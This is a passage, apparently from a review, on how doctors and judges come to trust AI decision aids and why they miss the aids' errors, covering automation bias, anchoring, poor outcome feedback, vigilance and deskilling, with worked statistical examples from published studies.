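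Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from AI. The label made no significant difference to the other doctors' ratings. Radiologists were also better at telling good advice from bad. They rated wrong advice about a point lower than good advice, compared with 0.4 of a point for the other doctors.

The label had no significant effect on the diagnoses, but the correctness of the advice did. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors' was about 38 points higher. The radiologists had expressed less trust in the AI but followed it just as readily. However, participants felt less confident when they followed wrong advice.

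Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as "susceptible", meaning that they accepted both pieces of wrong advice. This applied to 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected both. Because each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, these figures are close to what chance would produce and are weak evidence for two types of doctor. The radiologists accepted about half of the wrong advice overall. If all of them had been equally likely to accept each piece, about a quarter would have accepted both and a quarter would have rejected both.

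The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the researchers counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the doctor's alternative was also mistaken. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the advice caused. The participants were mostly young, had about six years' experience on average, and took part online for a place in a raffle. The central finding, that doctors often accept wrong advice, has held up with newer systems, including the LLM in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

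The X-ray experiment took 10 to 15 minutes, so it measured something close to participants' initial trust. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that people's trust in an algorithm may be quite different after repeated use. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

### Aversion and appreciation

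The radiologists' ratings are a mild case of algorithm aversion. But in other experiments, people followed advice more willingly when they believed it came from an algorithm, an effect that Logg, Minson and Moore called algorithm appreciation in 2019. Expertise seems to explain part of the difference. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that appreciation is weaker among people who know the subject well, and in their own experiment only the specialists rated the AI's advice lower. People who know little about a task have less reason to prefer their own view, and may be less able to see what the algorithm has left out.

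People are also more likely to be averse to algorithms after seeing one make a mistake, or when the alternative is their own judgment or that of someone they know. In the X-ray experiment, the alternative was a stranger, Dr Johnson. Radiologists choosing between CHEST-AI and a colleague they knew might have shown a stronger preference for the person.

Responsibility may matter too. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, although the controller was always the same. Trust had more influence on the decision when people thought the controller was automatic. One explanation is that they expected to share responsibility with a human partner but to bear it alone when using a machine. If so, doctors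 and judges, who answer personally for their decisions, have a reason to be warier of a machine than of a colleague with the same record.

A questionnaire is a poor basis for calling a profession averse to algorithms, because people's stated preferences can differ from their behavior. In a 2002 study that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. The radiologists did almost the reverse, rating the AI lower but following it anyway.

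### What clinicians and judges report

*Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in 2023, found that clinicians who expected AI to reduce their workload trusted it more. Trust was not significantly related to how risky they thought AI was or how experienced they were. But those who saw more risk were less favourable to letting AI drive clinical decisions. These are correlations, and clinicians who already trust AI may simply expect more from it. If expecting to save time does create trust, though, it is another cue unrelated to accuracy.

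The most widely quoted figures for the courts come from a UNESCO survey at the end of 2023. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports that 44% of respondents had used AI tools for work, while 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Later accounts often misreport the 9% as the share of respondents who had received training, but it includes people whose organisations only issued guidelines and leaves out training taken elsewhere. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) adds that the survey had 563 respondents in 96 countries, including lawyers and prosecutors as well as judges, and that half of the AI users had tried it only once or used it about monthly. The respondents belonged to UNESCO's network, so they may not be typical.

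Use has probably grown since then, judging by the survey of US federal judges that Wu reported, though those judges are too different a group for a direct comparison. Courts also have more guidance now. UNESCO launched its final guidelines for courts in December 2025. It has since started a free online course with the University of Oxford, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and Oxford University launch global AI course for courts*.

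Gutiérrez and Peralta describe a 2024 survey of judges and court staff by Brazil's National Council of Justice. In it, 51.9% named lack of knowledge as a limit on using generative AI, 32.6% named distrust of its results, and more than 95% thought training would be appropriate.

Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed Colombian judges and court staff before and after a 50-hour course on AI in 2024, with 1,391 responses at the start and 824 at the end. At first 63% reported minimal knowledge of AI, and afterwards 85% claimed moderate or high familiarity. The share using AI at work rose from about a third to nearly half. Everyone had volunteered for the course, and the people who answered the second survey may have been the keener ones. The surveys also relied on self-reports, so they cannot show whether the course made anyone better at spotting a wrong answer. That skill matters because 59% used AI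 to search for case law, and more than 80% of users relied on free versions.

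## How experience changes trust, and why feedback is often missing

After a few weeks with the head-scan tool, the emergency doctor has some evidence of her own about how well it works. If she finds out which of its answers were right, she can revise the trust she formed on the first day.

### Trust as a running estimate

A simple model treats her trust as an estimate of how often the tool is right. Statisticians often represent such an estimate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Each right answer adds one to the first, and each wrong answer adds one to the second. Suppose she starts with Beta(8,2), roughly the confidence of someone who has seen the tool get eight scans right and two wrong. Her estimate is the mean, 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.80. After 20 more scans, 19 right and one wrong, she is at Beta(27,3), and her estimate has risen to 0.90.

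If an error counts five times as much with her as a success, the same 20 scans give Beta(27,7), with a mean of 0.79. She now trusts the tool slightly less than on the day it arrived, although it was right on 19 of the 20 scans.

More scans would not correct this. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model of this kind with separate weights for successes and failures, and worked out where trust settles after many cases. If r is the tool's accuracy, and w_s and w_f are the weights of a success and a failure, then:

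Long-run trust = (r × w_s) ÷ [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at r, the share of cases the tool gets right, and so ends up calibrated. If failures count five times as much as successes, trust settles at 0.79 for a tool that is right 95% of the time and at 0.64 for one that is right 90% of the time.

The doctor could defend the extra weight on the grounds that one error can reveal a whole class of them. If the tool misread a scan because the patient moved, she should trust it less on scans with movement and about as much as before on the rest. A single number for her trust would hide that difference. The serious harm done by a missed bleed is a weaker defence, because she already allows for it when she decides how probable a bleed must be before she orders another scan. If she also marks down the tool's accuracy, she counts the harm twice.

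### How trust moves from trial to trial

Researchers study how people revise their trust by asking them to rate it after every case. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

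Trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 after a wrong one. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern in 1992 in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where trust rose slowly over 60 trials but dropped sharply at each of two pump faults.

When someone's trust stands at 75, it has 25 points to gain and 75 to lose, so in the Beta model an error moves it three times as far as a success even if both have equal weight. A threefold difference therefore doesn't show that people give failures three times the weight of successes. The level trust eventually reached is better evidence of the weights. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, and if we treat the ratings as estimates of accuracy, Guo and Yang's formula implies that failures counted about 1.4 to 2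 times as much as successes. Participants were therefore somewhat too hard on the aids, but the weight they gave failures was far below the factor of five in the example, and they trusted the more accurate aids more.

Guo and Yang estimated the weights of successes and failures directly from the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated drones over 100 trials. Most participants also gave failures more weight. Trust usually changed a lot at first and then stabilised, but some people's trust kept fluctuating, and four people almost always reported very low trust. Hospitals should therefore allow for a few sceptical staff who may continue to distrust a system however well it performs.

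People also judged the aid by things that had little to do with its accuracy. In the picture experiment, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when a participant gave up a right answer to follow it, but by only 3.7 when the participant ignored it, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake. A doctor who catches a bleed that a tool missed may likewise dismiss the error, even though it is as much evidence about the tool's accuracy as a miss that harms a patient.

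Errors on easy cases may reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. When participants ended with a wrong answer after wrong advice, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their own first answer had been right and by 4.2 points if it had been wrong, though this difference could be due to chance. People might reasonably doubt an aid's other answers if it fails at something they find easy. But image-reading software can fail on scans that people find easy and still do well on harder ones, so an easy mistake is weaker evidence of poor overall ability in software than in a colleague.

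The timing of an error also affects trust. If the tool gets the doctor's first scan wrong and she counts the error five times, her estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.53. If the error comes after 19 successes, her estimate falls only from 0.93 to 0.79. In the model, both orders lead to the same estimate after 20 scans, but in practice they may not. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes led to scepticism and under-reliance in later decisions. One possible reason is that a doctor who stops looking at the tool's answers after an early error never sees the 19 successes that would have restored her trust.

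Trust can also recover for poor reasons. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a robot whose failures lowered their trust by about 20 points out of 100. After the robot showed a sad face and apologised, they regained 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in another, although an apology isn't evidence that a robot will do better. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports that trust in a robot that helps people bathe fell when it began to make errors, then nearly returned to its starting level while the errors continued. Participants may have found the errors minor. A doctor who simply gets used to a tool's mistakes is as badly calibrated as one who never trusts it again after them, though people may respond differently to a risk score than to a robot.

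### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Ratings of a system do not show whether people will keep using it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested people's willingness to use an algorithm by asking them to bet on either its forecasts or a human's. In the first of their five studies, 361 people used application files to predict how business students had performed relative to their classmates. Before betting, some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

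People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen their own. Across the five studies, people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had watched it do better. The humans' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and nearly twice as large in another task about airline passengers. People were also less likely to choose the model after seeing its results when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own.

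Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's errors clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the control group knew only that "thoughtful analysts" had put together a sophisticated model, and it was actually off by about 23 percentiles on average. But after seeing the model perform, participants made the costly mistake of being about as confident in the human's forecasts as in the model's, and most then bet on the human.

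Dietvorst and colleagues repeated one of the studies with 1,036 people, because similar earlier experiments had given weaker results, and found the same effect. But the participants were people in a university laboratory and online workers with a few dollars at stake. They also had to accept or reject the model for every forecast in the next round, whereas a doctor can follow a tool on one scan and overrule it on the next. Experience does not always reduce trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), telling people the outcomes generally raised both their trust and their performance over time. But after a case in which the AI system did worse than they did, their trust fell, and so did their performance on the next case.

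Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people were much more willing to use an algorithm when they had slight control over its output. They asked 288 people to predict 20 students' test results and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule any 10 of the 20, 73% did. Those who could adjust every forecast moved them by less than five percentiles on average. In another experiment, the size of the permitted change made no difference to how many people chose the model. People who could make changes also kept their confidence in the model after it erred.

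The participants who could make changes forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model, which was better at forecasting than they were. With a poor tool, the same freedom might make people more comfortable with bad advice. Most doctors and judges can already reject an output entirely, so the finding matters most for a hospital or court that is considering removing that power.

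### Why doctors and judges get poor feedback

In most of these experiments, people could soon see whether the machine had been right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes a step in which users learn whether their decision and the AI system's advice were correct before they rate their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser to the quality of its advice only when they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser with a perfect record was no more persuasive than one whose earlier advice had all been wrong. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in interactive conversations where the participant was already confident of the truth.

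Because of the selective labels problem, a judge gets no such feedback on the people she detains. Suppose she decides 1,000 cases and releases 700 people, of whom 105 are rearrested. If 40% of the 300 people she detained would also have been rearrested, she detained 180 who would not have been. If the figure is 15%, the same as for those she released, she detained 255 who would not have been, but her records would look the same either way.

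The missing outcomes also limit what a judge can learn about the risk score. If she releases people with high scores and few are rearrested, she has evidence that the score overstates the risk. If she detains everyone with a high score, she never tests those scores and may come to trust them because nothing contradicts them. Since the only errors she sees are releases that went wrong, experience could also make her detain more people, leaving her with even fewer outcomes to learn from. Researchers who study judges' overrides also lack outcomes for the people who were detained.

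Doctors usually find out whether a suspicion was correct by acting on it, so they get less feedback when they don't act. If a radiologist recalls a woman whose mammogram an AI tool has flagged, further tests will usually show whether the woman has cancer. The radiologist therefore learns about false alarms quickly, but about missed cancers slowly, or never if another hospital treats the patient. This could lead the radiologist to doubt the tool's alarms and trust its all-clears, even though wrong all-clears are the most dangerous errors.

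The doctor may also assume the tool was right whenever she hears nothing more about a case. Suppose a poor tool clears 100 scans, ten of them wrongly, and she hears about only two of the ten. If she counts the other eight as right answers, her belief moves from Beta(8,2) to Beta(106,4), with a mean of 0.96. If she knew all the outcomes, it would be Beta(98,12), with a mean of 0.89. A judge who uses an LLM to draft rulings can make the same mistake. She will probably hear about an invented precedent if a lawyer looks it up. But if the draft misdescribes a real precedent and nobody objects, she will remember it as a good draft.

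### How little a clean record proves

Even with complete feedback, rare errors take a long time to show up. Suppose the doctor has checked 100 of the tool's answers against confirmed diagnoses and found no mistakes. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance of 100 right answers in a row is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%. If she knows the outcomes of just 25 of the 100 cases, she can rule out only rates above about 11%.

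| Checked cases, none wrong | Error rates excluded |
|---|---|
| **25** | Above about 11% |
| **100** | Above about 3% |
| **300** | Above about 1% |
| **3,000** | Above about 0.1% |

With more cases, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the same answer. The calculation assumes the checked cases are a random sample. If the 25 known outcomes all come from patients who returned because they felt worse, they will probably include more errors than the other 75.

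The doctor knows even less about how often the tool misses a bleed, which is the error she fears most. If 5% of her 100 patients had a bleed, only five scans tested whether the tool can find one. Even if it found all five, she can rule out only miss rates above about 45%.

Chance will also lead doctors who use the same tool to different opinions of it. If the tool is wrong on 1% of scans, then after each doctor has checked 100 scans, about 37% of doctors will have seen no errors, 37% will have seen one and 26% will have seen two or more. They may disagree about whether the tool is any good only because they have seen different samples. Thirty doctors who pooled their checked cases would have 3,000 to judge it by.

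### Why one session is a poor guide to long use

Wang and Baiocchi found that the typical participant in a randomised trial of algorithmic advice made only 28 decisions. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, more than half of these participants would never see an error. Researchers who want to study errors therefore include many more of them. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, for example, a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Participants in such experiments see mistakes much more often than they would with a good tool in a hospital, and they have little time to get used to the tool or bored with it.

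Wang and Baiocchi compare people with different histories at the same moment to separate the effects of first use from those of long use. The figures below are invented and describe four groups of doctors six months into a trial.

| Doctors' history with the tool | Decisions right |
|---|---|
| **Never had it** | 80% |
| **Get it today for the first time** | 86% |
| **Have had it for six months** | 83% |
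| **Had it for six months and lose it today** | 77% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here six percentage points. The habituation effect is the change that comes from continued use, here a loss of three points, which leaves an overall benefit of only three points after six months. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have just lost the tool and those who never had it. Here it is minus three points, which suggests that the doctors' own skills have declined. A one-session experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

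Different patterns in these effects suggest different remedies. If a tool does harm at first but helps later, doctors could practise on old cases before using it on patients. If an early benefit fades, doctors may have begun to accept everything the tool produces or to ignore it. Researchers cannot tell which from the figures, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

Many trials switch the tool on for a random selection of cases, which can also misrepresent the effect of full use. Wang and Baiocchi show this with a simple model of growing automation bias. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, and constant use would eventually make doctors 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. A trial that shows them its answer on half the scans gives them half the exposure, so the increase is only 10 points. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.8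 points of accuracy, because doctors gain 0.9 points from cases where the tool is right and lose 0.1 from cases where it is wrong. The trial would therefore understate the tool's long-run effect on accuracy by 8 points. If doctors were instead coming to ignore a useful tool because of its mistakes, the trial would overstate the benefit.

They recommend the "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers randomly assign some doctors always to have the tool, some never to have it, some to gain it at different times, and some to lose it at different times. This produces all four groups in the table at each stage. If the doctors influence one another, researchers may need to randomise whole departments or hospitals.

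The design needs many participants because only a few doctors start or stop using the tool at any one time. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when the habit was strong, and more than about 3,600 when it was weak. The typical trial in the paper's review had 89. A smaller trial can still compare doctors who always have the tool with doctors who never do, but it will not separate the effect of first using the tool from the effect of habit.

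Some evidence about long-term use comes from clinics. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and Baiocchi, conducted an observational study at several centres to examine the risk that endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. Such a study cannot easily separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same period, and Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence for deskilling "nascent". If the effect is real, it would make the feedback problem worse, because a doctor's own reading is often her only immediate check on the tool.

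### When an update makes the record obsolete

All these calculations assume that the tool stays the same. Guo and Yang's model assumes constant ability, and Wang and Baiocchi's trial design assumes that nobody updates the algorithm during the trial. But vendors revise the software that hospitals and courts use, so what a supervisor has learned about a tool can become out of date.

Suppose the doctor has followed up 500 scans, of which the tool got 475 right. Her belief has moved from Beta(8,2) to Beta(483,27), and her estimate of 0.95 is accurate. Then the vendor installs an update that handles the hospital's scanner badly, and accuracy falls to 85%. After 100 more scans, 15 of them wrong, her estimate has fallen only to 0.93. It will reach 0.90 after about 480 scans with the new version, provided she learns the outcome of every one. If she had treated the updated tool as a new product and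 gone back to Beta(8,2), the first 100 scans would have brought her estimate to 0.85.

If she started afresh after every update, she would discard useful evidence when little had changed. She could instead keep a fraction of the old tally. If she kept a tenth, her estimate would be 0.88 after the same 100 scans. The right fraction depends on what the vendor changed, so she needs to know that an update has happened and what it changed.

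An update to an AI tool can mislead a radiologist even if the tool's average accuracy stays at 95%. Over two years, she may have learned that it fails on scans where the patient moved, and started reading those herself. If the new version handles movement well but misreads scans taken after surgery, she will check the wrong scans. Distrust can also become outdated, so a colleague who stopped trusting the tool after it missed a bleed three years ago may be rejecting answers from software that no longer makes that mistake.

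## Why supervisors miss the system's errors

A doctor can know exactly how often an AI tool misreads head scans and still miss one of its errors. Suppose the tool reports no bleed on a scan that has a thin one close to the skull. The doctor may have read that result first and then taken the bleed for a flaw in the image. She may have looked hard only at the areas the tool marked, or skipped the last few images because she already had an answer. After months without seeing the tool miss a bleed, she may have stopped expecting it to. Or she may have lost the ability to recognise such a thin bleed. The hospital's records would look the same in each case, because they show only that a doctor accepted a wrong all-clear, but the remedies differ. Withholding the tool's answer until she has read the scan might prevent the first kind of mistake, but it would not help a doctor who can no longer recognise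 the bleed.

Most experiments measure the combined result of these mechanisms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

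*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

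Some of this reliance was a reasonable response to the evidence. If a radiologist's belief about the product's accuracy started at Beta(8,2), ten right answers in a row would move it to Beta(18,2), raising the estimated accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these readings with readings done without AI. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misrated without AI.

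### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means that people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little in response to later evidence. It is easiest to see when doctors commit to their own answers before seeing the system's. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians five cases each of rare blood diseases. For each case, the physicians wrote down a diagnosis, answered again after seeing an LLM's ten most likely diagnoses, and gave a final answer after reading the model's reasoning.

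The less experienced physicians became more accurate with the model's help, while specialists gained no significant benefit. When the model's list of diagnoses omitted the right one, physicians' performance often failed to improve or declined. In cases of decline, the physician had already given a better answer on the same record, so the case was not simply too hard for her. She might have changed her mind on a second look without the list, but the list is the likelier cause.

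In an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, wrong X-ray advice misled doctors about as much when it was attributed to a radiologist as when it was attributed to an AI. A hospital therefore could not solve the problem by making doctors more wary of software in particular.

Anchoring is hard to distinguish from sensible deference. A doctor who knows that a tool is better than she is ought to move towards its answer, and she will sometimes be wrong as a result. A cleaner test would give two groups the same scans and the same advice, but show the advice to one group before the scan and to the other afterwards. Both groups would have the same information when they decided, so any difference in how often they accepted wrong advice would come from the order.

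### A narrower search

Eye-tracking shows whether a reader looked at the location of an error. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations with and without an AI system's marks, in a set deliberately enriched with errors. Of the cancers that the system failed to mark, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

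AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in these cases the readers also fixed their eyes less often and for less time. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a finding. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues' study, this experiment compared the same readers with and without AI, so the difficulty of seeing the cancers can't fully explain the 32-point drop. But the experiment included only ten people, and a median over a handful of missed cancers can change a lot if one or two readings differ.

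The readers coped much better with marks on healthy tissue. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they maintained good specificity, so they seldom recalled healthy women because of a false mark, even though they spent less time looking. With a false mark, readers know which area to inspect and reject. To find an unmarked cancer, they have to search the rest of the image, and they may have cut that search short.

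Guiding a reader's eyes is also how such a system helps. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) described an eye-tracking study in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. Taib and colleagues, by contrast, found that readers' gaze changed only when the system's suggestions were false, so the studies disagree about whether correct marks change where people look. If they do, a hospital cannot expect readers to keep that benefit and still search unmarked areas exactly as they did before, unless it gives them more time.

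### Saved effort

*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, argues that people tend to take the mentally easier path, which often means accepting an automated answer at face value. It cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. These figures don't show why the clinicians accepted the diagnosis, though. Some may have studied the trace closely and misread it themselves.

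Reading times are slightly more direct evidence. According to AuntMinnie, readers in the eye-tracking experiment spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. They may have relaxed when nothing was marked, or the cases with many marks may have been more complex.

Doctors who save effort in this way are not necessarily lazy. Suppose an independent second look at a scan takes two minutes and catches half of the tool's errors. If the tool is wrong on 30% of scans, checking 100 scans takes 200 minutes and catches 15 errors. If it is wrong on 2%, the same 200 minutes catch one. A doctor with a full waiting room will soon spend that time on other work, and on most days she will see no sign that this was a mistake.

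In 2025 Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors who know about an LLM's weaknesses will check its output. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

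Three physicians scored the answers for diagnosis, use of evidence and proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

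These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the recommendations did no harm in the other three, the drop in the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from being misled with the loss of the help that a correct recommendation would have given. Doctors working without AI might have scored between the two groups or below both. The trial does show that 20 hours of instruction and complete freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect these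 physicians from its errors. Qazi and colleagues have since run a second trial to test whether behavioural nudges at the moment of decision work better.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens concerns attention. But supervisors may also catch fewer rare errors without any loss of attention, because rarity changes how much suspicion is worth acting on. Take a doctor with a sensitivity, d′, of 2, much better than in the earlier worked example. If e is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, and she wants as many correct decisions as possible, her best criterion is:

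c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(1 − e) ÷ e]

When 30% of outputs are wrong, the supervisor's threshold for rejecting an output, c, is 0.42, and she rejects 72% of the wrong outputs and 8% of the right ones. When 2% are wrong, c rises to 1.95, and she rejects 17% of the wrong outputs and fewer than 0.2% of the right ones. She can still tell right outputs from wrong ones just as well as before, but she accepts moderately suspicious outputs because they are now nearly always right.

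That would be sensible if all mistakes were equally bad. If accepting a wrong output is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, her best criterion at the 2% error rate falls back to 0.47, and she should reject about 70% of the wrong outputs and 7% of the right ones. For every 1,000 scans, she would object correctly to 14 outputs and wrongly to about 69, and the hospital would have to tolerate the needless objections. If her colleagues complain about them, or if she gets tired of being wrong, she will drift towards the criterion that misses most of the errors.

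Direct clinical evidence for this shift is thin, because researchers usually include far more errors than a good tool makes.

### Losing the skill that would reveal the error

A doctor who checks carefully can still miss an error if she has lost the skill to recognise it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, looking only at colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

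Sánchez reports that the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before the tool was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% of those afterwards (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured. All of the endoscopists were experienced, so trainees failing to learn does not explain the decline.

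Sánchez calls the result an early signal, since the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could also explain it. The mix of patients is the most serious of these, because the procedures doctors still did without the tool once it was in routine use may have differed from those they did before, for instance if they kept the tool for patients at higher risk. Even if the drop is real, endoscopists used to a tool that draws boxes around growths may have looked less actively when it was off without having lost any skill, and could recover quickly.

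The study also measured what endoscopists found without the tool, not whether they noticed growths that the tool missed. Both tasks need the same ability, so a lasting decline would weaken supervision, though this is an inference. While the tool is running, however, it can help doctors find more adenomas. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic could therefore find more adenomas overall even if its doctors became worse at catching those the tool misses.

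### Twelve harmful readings in 5,264

The results of a lung pathology trial look surprisingly mild compared with those of experiments in which wrong advice does so much damage. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with an AI model's prediction displayed and once without. The two readings were four weeks apart and in random order, giving 5,264 pairs. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it.

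Guo and colleagues counted a reading as strict harm when a pathologist was right without the model but gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model when using it. This happened in 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. In 477 readings, pathologists were wrong without the model and right with it.

The pathologists were not especially good at resisting the model's wrong predictions. Their final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of the 120 readings where it was wrong (77.5%). But in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The model mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also got wrong on their own, so its errors could rarely turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

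The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often wrong predictions spoiled a correct diagnosis. Among the 120 readings, the pathologists ended with the right diagnosis in 26, and in one they were wrong in a different way from the model. They had at most 39 correct diagnoses to lose, assuming they had been right without AI in all 27 of these readings, and they lost at least 12, or 31%. Their RSR was therefore probably below 0.7, although the readings with and without AI took place weeks apart and do not fit the definition exactly.

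These figures rest on only 15 cases with a wrong prediction, each read by all eight pathologists for a total of 120 readings. The model was also trained partly on slides made at the pathologists' own hospital, and it might make more errors elsewhere. Some changes from right to wrong are ordinary inconsistency. In 20 of the 32 pairs of readings where accuracy was lost, the pathologist had not adopted an error from the model.

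Over-reliance was not the main source of mistakes. In roughly 350 readings, the pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis even though the model showed them the right one. The model was right in 97.7% of the readings, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

### What planted errors do to the estimates

The mammography experiment measured how often a supervisor accepts a wrong output when she meets one, while the lung trial measured how often this happens across all her work, which also depends on how many outputs are wrong. The table applies the accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues measured to two error rates, the one in their experiment and the lung model's.

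| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings if 30% of suggestions are wrong | Right ratings if 2.3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 62% | 78% |
| **Moderate** | 64% | 80% |
| **Very experienced** | 71% | 81% |

At the lower rate, wrong suggestions would hardly affect overall accuracy, although each one would be just as likely to mislead the radiologists. The calculation assumes that the radiologists would behave the same way at both rates. If people become less suspicious when errors are rare, as the criterion example suggests, the radiologists would accept a larger share of the wrong suggestions.

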